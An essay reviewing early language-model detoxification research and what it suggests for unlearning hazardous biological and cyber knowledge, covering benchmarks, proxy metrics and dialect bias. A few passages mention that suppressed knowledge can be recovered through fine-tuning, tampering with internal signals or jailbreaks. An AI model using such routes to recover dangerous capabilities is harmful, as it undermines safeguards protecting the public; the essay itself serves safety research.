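# What early language model detoxification foreshadowed about unlearning hazardous knowledge

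## Detoxification, unlearning and the question of what carries over

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts well across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests.

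Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text well, so a forum thread full of insults makes it better at continuing insults, and a virology paper makes it better at continuing virology. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined web text like that used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found abusive posts and many news articles from unreliable sites. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) notes that completely cleaning a corpus of trillions of words is close to impossible.

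Researchers have tried to undo both kinds of learning. Between 2019 and 2022, many worked on toxic text and called this detoxification. From 2024, others tried to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from models, and called this unlearning. The later work borrowed some methods and a good deal of vocabulary from the earlier work, but it is less clear whether it also has the same problems.

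### Toxic text and hazardous knowledge

Most of this research defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition comes from the Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments. Detoxification is any change to a language model, its training data or its decoding (the procedure that picks words from the model's probabilities) that is meant to reduce this language. Gehman and colleagues, for example, continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents. In a separate test, they left the weights alone and set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero.

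*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) sets two goals for detoxification, to reduce toxic outputs and to preserve utility and quality on harmless inputs. The second goal matters because a model that avoids insults by losing its ability to write is useless. Utility is what the model can still do on tasks that the intervention did not target. A quick check on utility is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

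Hazardous knowledge means facts and procedures that could help someone cause mass harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual measure, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons work. It also introduces an unlearning method now known as RMU. The Perspective score and the WMDP score are both proxy metrics, easily computed numbers that stand in for the harm people care about. It is hard to count the users whom a chatbot drives out of a conversation, or to measure how much closer it brings an attacker to a working pathogen.

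### A standard from privacy law

Unlearning began with personal data, not toxic language or hazardous knowledge. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. A company can delete a row from a database, but a trained model has no such row, because each training example changes many weights and every later change depends on the earlier ones.

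Later papers usually trace machine unlearning to Cao and Yang in 2015. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave it a strict definition. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and one patient withdraws consent. Unlearning that patient's records succeeds if it results in the same probability distribution over models as training from scratch without them. The definition compares distributions because the order of the training examples varies from run to run, so the same data can produce different weights and there is no single correct model to compare against.

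In practice, unlearning has to be approximate. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define this as keeping the distance between the distributions of the unlearned model and a model retrained without the target data within some tolerance τ. They leave open whether to measure that distance in the models' weights or in their behaviour.

Retraining meets the standard by construction, but it takes too much computation for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing the training data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions by vote. A deletion request then requires retraining on only one shard. This was about 4.6 and 2.5 times faster than full retraining on two simple tasks. On ImageNet, a large image collection, it was only about 1.4 times faster, and accuracy fell more. The scheme suits large language models even less, since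 much of their ability comes from training one big model on all the data together.

Most unlearning of language models therefore starts from the finished model and trains it a little more. The researcher assembles a forget set, texts that stand for what the model should lose, and a retain set, texts that stand for what it should keep. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the common form of the objective:

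total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training by making the forget-set text less probable at each step, a method called gradient ascent. Used alone, this can wreck the model. The retain loss counters the damage, either by training normally on the retain set or by penalizing predictions there that drift from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of this loss. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still defines the goal by reference to retraining and describes the usual practice as balancing a forget loss against a retain loss.

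The retraining standard fits hazardous knowledge badly. The forget set might hold papers on enhanced pandemic pathogens and the retain set general biology, but those papers are only a sample of what the model may have read on the subject. Ken Liu's *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024) gives the example that Joe Biden is the US president, a fact that appears in news articles, books and text messages. It is also unclear whether a model that unlearns Biden must unlearn the colour of his cat. Yoon and colleagues similarly ask whether forgetting how to make bombs covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, and observe that the answer has to come from a policy decision because it cannot be read off a dataset.

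They conclude that the word "unlearning" should keep its strict meaning and that WMDP instead measures the suppression of a capability. In one of their examples, a model is trained on mathematical solutions that the developer had no right to use and must then make the model unlearn. If the model merely stops answering those questions, a simple test counts that as success, even though the model keeps the general skill it gained from the solutions.

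The complaint about loose language is fair, but the retraining standard has its own defect as a safety goal. A model retrained without the dangerous papers might work out their contents from the biology it still has, and it would then meet the standard and remain dangerous. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general problem with Spiderman. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of him from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines success by outcome. The system should no longer retain or exhibit the knowledge or behaviour in the forget set, and its performance on unrelated tasks should stay the same. Unlearning in this looser sense, now the common one, is any change to a trained model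 that makes it lose chosen knowledge or behaviour without retraining from scratch.

### Removal and suppression

A model may fail to state a fact because the fact is no longer in its weights (removal), or because something stops the model from expressing what its weights still hold (suppression). The two can look identical on an ordinary test.

Unlearning methods are not always labelled correctly. Ren and colleagues sort them by intention and classify gradient ascent as removal. They classify RMU as suppression, although Li and colleagues introduced it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. Their reason is that RMU scrambles the model's internal response to forget-set text instead of reversing what the model learned from it.

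Ren and colleagues also suggest that privacy law may require real removal, while suppression could be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. That seems too optimistic about suppression. It may be enough while a company keeps the weights on its own servers and monitors inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it or tamper with its internal signals. Even for closed models, Łucki and colleagues explain, unlearning was attractive because the knowledge would stay out of reach after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its trained refusals. Suppression alone offers much less assurance of that.

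### From insults to pathogens, 2019 to 2026

Gehman and colleagues cited two 2019 papers, one by Sheng and colleagues and one by Wallace and colleagues, as evidence that models trained on web text drift into biased and offensive output. In 2020 they released their own benchmark, found that harmless prompts could still lead to toxic continuations, and wrote that models needed to "unlearn" toxicity. They put the word in quotation marks, and at that point it was a figure of speech.

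A year later, Xu and colleagues described fine-tuning on non-toxic text as a way to erase a model's knowledge of toxicity through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old learning when it trains on something new. This is already the outline of an unlearning method, since it trains the model on what it should keep and relies on it to forget the rest.

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) headed their main experiment "Unlearning Toxicity from Language Models". They had the model write continuations, scored each for toxicity with the Perspective API and sorted them into five groups by score. They then trained the model on all five groups, with a tag in front of each text to mark its group and a penalty to keep the model close to its original predictions. After training, they used only the tag for the least toxic group to generate text. With the larger GPT-2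 they used, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, while the perplexity of the output rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. The size of the drop in toxicity is hard to interpret because Perspective supplied both the training signal and the toxicity measurement. However, human raters also judged the new model's text less toxic than the original model's more often than the reverse.

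Quark does not fit the privacy definition of unlearning, because it targets a score rather than a set of documents. The unlearning literature still adopted it. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists it in a survey table of unlearning work, next to the task-vector method of 2022. A task vector is the difference in weights between a model and a copy fine-tuned on some material, in this case toxic text. Subtracting that difference from the original model should make it less toxic.

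In October 2023, *Large Language Model Unlearning* extended this work to dangerous requests by applying gradient ascent to harmful answers, such as replies to a user who asks how to hurt people. It argues that this is more efficient than training on human preferences, which lowers the probability of a harmful answer only indirectly and requires many good examples as well as bad ones. When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024, they cited earlier attempts to erase gender information, harmful behaviours and fictional universes from models, but objected that nobody had shown that those methods eliminate scientific knowledge.

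Some unlearning researchers also hoped that a model would forget unwanted material if they trained it only on other material. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) includes a baseline that fine-tunes a model on safe answers only, "hoping for a catastrophic forgetting" of the harmful ones. Ken Liu describes the same hope among entrants to a 2023 unlearning competition on face images. This closely resembles the idea in Xu and colleagues' work, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it came from them, since catastrophic forgetting has been a familiar idea in neural network research since 1989.

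Citations are firmer evidence, and some of them are warnings. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biology papers out of a model's training data. They cite Xu and colleagues on cultural bias in deciding what counts as harmful, and a 2021 detoxification study by Welbl and colleagues on both that bias and damage to data quality. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Gonen and Goldberg showed that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) were less robust than they had seemed. Influence now runs the other way too, as *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several unlearning papers. There is also some overlap in people, since Yejin Choi is an author of *RealToxicityPrompts*, *Quark* and the sceptical paper by Bogen and colleagues.

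So the connection was not drawn only in hindsight, though it is weak in places. Each warning takes up a sentence or less, which shows that the researchers knew the earlier work but not that they had compared the two problems closely. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) later compared toxicity and dangerous knowledge directly and argued that each needs its own unlearning objective.

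### Four parallels and a doubt

Four difficulties of detoxification could plausibly return when the target is hazardous knowledge.

1. **Proxy metrics:** a method can improve the score without reducing the harm that the score stands for.
2. **Entanglement:** harmful and benign material overlap, in the data or inside the model, so that taking out one damages the other.
3. **Recovery:** what a method seems to have removed may come back, which researchers check with a relearning test, a brief round of further training to see whether the lost knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it anew.
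4. **Loss of general ability:** the change may make the model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with the target.

O'Brien and colleagues raise the main doubt in connection with filtering. They argue that toxicity is a propensity, a tendency to behave in some way that requires no precise knowledge, while hazardous knowledge consists of exact facts from a small part of the training data. Experience with one may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

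## RealToxicityPrompts and the check of its score against human judgement

Many researchers measured detoxification with RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. A model receives the first half of a sentence and writes a continuation, which the Perspective API scores for toxicity.

### How the benchmark works

The sentences come from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare there, so a random sample would have contained few of them. Gehman and colleagues therefore scored the sentences with Perspective, which gives every text a number between 0 and 1, and picked 100,000, with 25,000 from each quarter of that range. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, on average about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), as the prompt. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above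 0.5, which gave about 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones.

Half of the full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, but only about a fifth of the prompts did. More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore be openings of sentences that turn toxic later, so as a group, these prompts are not typical harmless text.

For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The *expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The *toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that counts as toxic.

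Both numbers describe a model's worst output, not its typical output. If each continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, then

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^25

If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 are harmless is 0.97^25, or about 47%. The toxicity probability is then about 53%, even though 97% of what the model writes is harmless.

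There is a good case for such a strict test. Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a large Google model on the same prompts in *GLaM* and remarked that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. By the formula above, that rate gives a toxicity probability of about 22%.

All five models that Gehman and colleagues first tested were well above that, with toxicity probabilities from 0.44 to 0.60 on non-toxic prompts. Size made little difference, since GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scored 0.48 and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored 0.50.

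### Fine-tuning on non-toxic text

The simplest of Gehman and colleagues' remedies that worked well was to continue training GPT-2 on clean text, about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText. This lowered the toxicity probability from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic ones. Training on the most toxic documents instead raised the probabilities to 0.96 and 0.77.

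The drop is larger than it looks, because the formula compresses differences near the top of the scale. If every prompt carried the same risk, the fall from 0.88 to 0.59 would mean the share of toxic continuations fell from about 8% to 3.5%. On non-toxic prompts, the share would have fallen from about 2.6% to 1%, which is roughly the rate that worried Du and colleagues. So fine-tuning probably removed more than half of the toxic output. It did little visible damage, as perplexity on web text rose only from 18.04 to 18.57.

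Banning a list of slurs and swearwords achieved much less, with toxicity probabilities of 0.81 and 0.43. This suggests most of the high-scoring text did not depend on the listed words.

The lowest scores, 0.49 and 0.17, came from PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which steers the model as it generates text, without changing its weights. A small classifier predicts from the model's internal activations whether the text is becoming toxic. PPLM then uses the gradient of that prediction to shift the activations in the direction that makes toxicity less likely, before the model picks its next word. This took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt. Part of PPLM's lead may come from this smaller sample. With a 3% risk per continuation, the chance of at least one toxic text is 53% in 25 continuations but only 26% in 10.

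None of the methods reliably prevented toxic output. For 327 prompts, every model, detoxified or not, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic, but some were innocuous and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". Gehman and colleagues wondered whether further training could ever make a model fully forget toxic text. They suggested that the model might have memorized some of it, or that toxic examples might affect the model more strongly than others.

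RealToxicityPrompts also includes a small check of Perspective's scores against the researchers' own judgement. The two agreed on 88% of 100 human-written documents and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. This was tolerable for a model that often produced toxic text, but nobody yet knew how well the score would work for a model that rarely did.

### Pushing the score to zero

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the automatic toxicity score to about as low as it could go, then asked people to rate the output. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In C4, 0.6% of documents scored as toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's training data.

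They tried three methods, alone and together. The first was to score the training documents with Perspective, remove those above a threshold and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These thresholds are very strict, since content moderators would normally use one between 0.7 and 0.9. The strictest filter removed a document if Perspective gave it a 6% chance of being toxic.

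The second method filtered the model's output. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score. Welbl and colleagues built this classifier on BERT, an older Google language model, so that Perspective would not both select the texts and grade them. They still used Perspective for the training data because it matched the final test most closely. The third method was PPLM.

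The toxicity probabilities were as follows.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 |

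The full combination scored 0.00 with no prompt. Compared with PPLM on GPT-2, which had the best earlier results, it scored 6 times lower on toxic prompts and 17 times lower on non-toxic ones, leaving almost no room for improvement on this benchmark.

The output filter alone did better than the strictest training filter on both kinds of prompt, and it required no retraining. But it only suppresses toxic text, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

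### What the human raters found

Welbl and colleagues gave raters 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens from each version of the model. At least three raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. High-scoring continuations had become so rare that a random sample would have contained hardly any, so the researchers included extra ones and reweighted the averages to correct for this.

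With few exceptions, versions with lower automatic scores also got lower toxicity ratings from people. Whatever Perspective's flaws, the detoxification methods did reduce the toxicity that people see.

Welbl and colleagues also looked at individual continuations that scored above 0.75, which should be clearly toxic. For the strongly detoxified versions of the model, most were false positives, texts that Perspective flagged but people considered harmless. A description of a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90, as did a confused passage about salmon farming nations and small fish. An advertisement for learning the double bass and bassoon in ten weeks scored 0.95.

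The evidence is weakest for the most heavily detoxified version, which had only three continuations in the top band. Agreement between Perspective and the raters also did not decline steadily as the researchers added methods. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical ordering, 0 no relation) was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 with the strictest training filter, 0.17 with the output filter as well, and 0.49 again with PPLM added to both. The finding about false positives is therefore better supported for the two filters than for all three methods together.

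The raters also disagreed with each other, reaching 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The instructions did not make clear whether quoted insults, satire or rudeness towards Nazis should count as toxic. The work was also unpleasant, and about 62% of the raters reported that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. These problems help explain why researchers preferred an automatic score.

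Even perfect raters would measure only a proxy. The usual definition ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. The same insult may drive some readers away and hold others' attention. The paper adds that the people who labelled Perspective's training data could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if they did not expect it to make anyone leave.

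### Why most of the flags were wrong

The false positives result largely from the base rate, which is how common toxic text is. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of the toxic texts (its recall) and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones in a set of 10,000.

If 20% of 10,000 texts are toxic, the classifier flags 1,800 of the 2,000 toxic texts and 400 of the 8,000 harmless ones. About 82% of its 2,200 flags are correct.

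If detoxification then lowers the toxic share to 1%, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 toxic texts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Now only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, about 15%. The classifier still distinguishes toxic from harmless texts as well as before, but a smaller share of its flags are correct because far fewer texts are toxic.

This also explains how a harmless text can score 0.9. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective, normalized the scores on a set of texts, half of which were toxic. In such a set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. Where only one text in 100 is toxic, the same score means odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

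That calculation assumes that Perspective separates toxic from harmless text as accurately in model output as in its own reference set. It is probably less accurate on model output, because it was trained on online comments, not machine-written prose. The output filter may have reduced its accuracy further. The filter removes texts that the BERT classifier labels toxic, so the high-scoring texts that remain are mostly ones for which the two classifiers give different results.

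Below a certain level, then, the score may be a poor measure of toxicity, and Welbl and colleagues warn that optimizing it further might only worsen the side effects. One sign of the score's limits is that the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's flagged continuations but in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter, since toxicity classifiers tend to react to identity terms. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear, so not all were false alarms.

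WMDP, the later test of hazardous knowledge, avoids the base-rate problem because all its questions are about that knowledge, but a model can answer some of them using shortcuts.

### The cost in general ability

Welbl and colleagues also measured what their model lost through detoxification. One test was LAMBADA, in which a model must predict a word that depends on the wider passage, not just the last few words. The original model got 50.1% right. With training filters at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, accuracy was 48.5%, 43.9% and 34.9%. An unfiltered model less than a third of the size, with 417 million parameters, got 41.9%, so the strictest filter reduced accuracy more than shrinking the model did.

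With the strictest filter, the loss on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 2.87 to 3.14, almost as high as the small model's 3.19. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose from about 18 to 23, compared with 24 for the small model.

Some of the increase in loss was intended, because a detoxified model should be worse at predicting toxic text. Loss rose by 34% on documents that scored 0.5 or more, but it also rose by 7% on documents that scored below 0.1, which is collateral damage. The researchers saw no signs that the models had overfitted to the smaller training sets. They did not separate the effect of removing toxic text from that of removing 78% of all text, so the figures measure the damage done by this particular filter, not by avoiding toxicity in general.

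A model trained on little toxic text is also worse at recognizing it. When Welbl and colleagues trained the PPLM classifier on the internal activations of the model with the most heavily filtered training data, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The drop is modest, but it matters for methods that rely on a model to detect its own toxic output.

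The damage was uneven across groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, even though the African-American English tweets already had the higher loss, 5.53 against 4.77.

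They then used such tweets as prompts. The strictest filter reduced the toxicity probability from 0.72 to 0.22 for African-American English and from 0.59 to 0.14 for White-aligned English, so Perspective's scores still differed between the dialects. Human raters' average toxicity ratings fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English, but these differences between dialects are well within the margin of error for 100 texts each.

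Loss can hide damage as well as reveal it. Suppose an output filter lets every text through with at least some small probability ε. The filter can then reduce the probability of a given text by at most a factor of ε. Loss is an average over all n tokens of a text, so it rises by no more than

−ln(ε) / n

For a text of 500 tokens and an ε of one in 100 million, that is less than 0.04. A filter that almost never let a model write about female actors would therefore barely change the model's loss on text about them. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but that a small gap does not rule it out.

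Detoxification might still be worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, for a product that writes short, polite passages. The human raters found the detoxified text less toxic and almost as well written. They also judged whether each continuation was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with its prompt, and no version differed from the original by more than four percentage points on any of these.

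But short passages are an easy test, because a model can write 100 fluent tokens and still be worse at following a long passage, which LAMBADA measures. The researchers also removed PPLM's most repetitive texts before the raters saw them. The results from the mildest training filter are better evidence for detoxification than the ratings, because the filter lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.63 and reduced the LAMBADA score by only 1.6 points.

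The trade-off persisted in newer models. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned several models on synthetic text to which GPT-2 assigned high probability but a copy of GPT-2 trained on hate speech assigned low probability. At the stronger of two settings, this halved the toxicity probability of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, from 0.58 to 0.29, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. Perplexity is a poor check on utility here, because the model wrote more predictable and less varied text, which improved the perplexity of its output from 8.6 to 7.7.

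As a control, they also fine-tuned another model, OPT-6.7B, on ordinary samples from GPT-2, which reduced its toxicity probability from 0.78 to 0.61. Almost any training on bland prose may therefore provide some of the benefit of fine-tuning on non-toxic text.

### A score that changed and is about to disappear

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective while researchers were using it. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one major change, a move to a single multilingual model that processes text without first splitting it into words. Jigsaw made other updates without announcing them, and users could not go back to an earlier version.

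In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the benchmark's prompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to about 5,000.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a sentence opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that defined arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some obscene compound words that Perspective used to miss now scored high. But even with these improvements, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

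Researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and compared them with new scores for their own methods. The paper introducing UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, did this. Only months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA texts and got an expected maximum toxicity of 23.6% instead of the published 33.2%. When they rescored every method, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had in print, and fine-tuning on non-toxic text looked better.

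The same problem affected HELM, a public comparison of language models that was then about six months old. Of its 37 models, 13 got a different toxicity score and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. Most of the changes were small, though, and the least toxic models stayed near the top. The errors could reverse close comparisons but do not overturn large effects like those in the table above.

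Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts at the same time whenever someone compares methods, which will soon be impossible with Perspective. The service is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped handling new access requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

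Perspective's closure affects a large body of work. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but researchers cannot use this archive to score new models' output.

Some researchers have already switched. Lu and colleagues scored UniDetox mainly with Detoxify, an open classifier that anyone can download and keep unchanged. However, Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They also warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

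## Detoxified models and African-American English

A classifier that reacts to certain words regardless of the speaker's intent most affects people who use those words in everyday speech. Xu and colleagues tested the effect on detoxified language models by comparing text in White-aligned English, the varieties associated with White Americans, with text in African-American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The dialect has its own grammar. For example, a speaker can say "he be driving" to mean that he drives habitually, or leave out the "is" in "he running".

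### Four methods and two dialects

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways. They fine-tuned it on non-toxic text, steered it with PPLM, and filtered its output by generating ten continuations and keeping the one a classifier scored as least toxic. The fourth method, GeDi, uses a second, smaller language model trained on non-toxic text to adjust the main model's word probabilities. A setting called ω controls the strength of the adjustment. All four methods relied on the same collection of online comments, which crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. The researchers dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, so raters largely agreed on most of the remaining labels.

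For the test, they used tweets in African-American English paired with equivalents in White-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 tweets that Perspective did not score as toxic and that contained at least one of 26 words for minority groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Mexican".

Detoxification raised perplexity substantially on toxic tweets, as intended. But PPLM also multiplied it by 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. This means the model gave a typical token about half its earlier probability in the White-aligned tweets and less than a quarter in the tweets about minorities. Training on comments and testing on tweets probably caused some of the damage, but that alone does not explain why the factor was about twice as large for one set of tweets. The true gap may be even larger, because filtering with Perspective had already removed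 the tweets about minorities that it wrongly scores as toxic.

Detoxification also worsened the model's performance more on African-American English than on White-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, ω, this ratio rose to almost 400. The trend is better evidence than the final number, because perplexity has no upper limit and rises steeply when a method pushes even a few words towards zero probability. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a hundredth of that strength. The gap between the dialects also grew with the strength of the other methods that change the model's probabilities.

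Crowdworkers' ratings better indicate what a user would notice. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first half of each of 50 tweets per dialect and had them write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each pair of continuations, one from the original GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant and which was closer in style to the tweet.

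All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered the quality of the text. More than 80% of raters found GeDi's text less relevant than the original model's, and only fine-tuning avoided a loss of fluency. Quality was consistently worse for prompts in African-American English, especially in relevance. Raters judged GeDi's text more relevant than the original model's only half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones. In one pair of prompts, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. PPLM continued the White-aligned version with an attempt to make him go away, and the African-American English version with a remark about heaven and Michigan.

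Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, though Welbl and colleagues found a matching pattern in a larger model. The paired tweets also differ in more than grammar. In the example above, the African-American version has a reclaimed slur where the other has "guy", so the experiment cannot separate the dialect's effect from the slur's.

### How a dialect becomes a sign of toxicity

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African-American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

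These correlations do not prove that the labels are wrong, because the smaller set came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, and the tweets this found in one dialect might really have been ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore had new raters judge 1,351 tweets. When raters saw only the text, they judged that tweets in African-American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the task named the dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, many of the original labels evidently depended on what the raters did not know about the dialect.

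A classifier trained on such labels reproduces the pattern. Sap and colleagues trained one on the smaller set, and it marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% in White-aligned English. It made the opposite error more often with White-aligned tweets, marking 7.9% of the hateful or offensive ones as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African-American English.

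Words that name minorities can correlate with toxicity labels even if every label is correct, because abusive comments often name the group they attack. Suppose 10% of all comments are toxic, but 40% of comments containing the word "Muslim" are. A classifier that raises its score whenever the word appears will make fewer errors on its training data, but it will also raise the score of a post about recipes for Muslim holidays.

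Detoxification then passes both correlations on to the language model. Fine-tuning uses text labelled non-toxic, which contains too little of the dialect and too few mentions of minorities, so the model forgets these along with the insults. PPLM, GeDi and the output filter steer each continuation away from text that resembles the toxic examples. Longer fine-tuning or stronger steering increases the loss, which would explain the rising ratio under GeDi.

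This account fits the results well, but Xu and colleagues did not test it by correcting the labels and detoxifying the model again. They expect the damage to affect users, since speakers of African-American English may have to switch dialects to get good answers. They also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### The word list behind C4

Developers can make the same mistake before training a model. C4, the collection of web pages on which Welbl and colleagues trained their model, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep these words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

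Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without its word-list filter to see what the filter had removed (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). It had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

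The list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labeled African-American English and 32% of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labeled White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. So most of these removals were arguably what the makers of C4 intended, but many were not. Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists at all.

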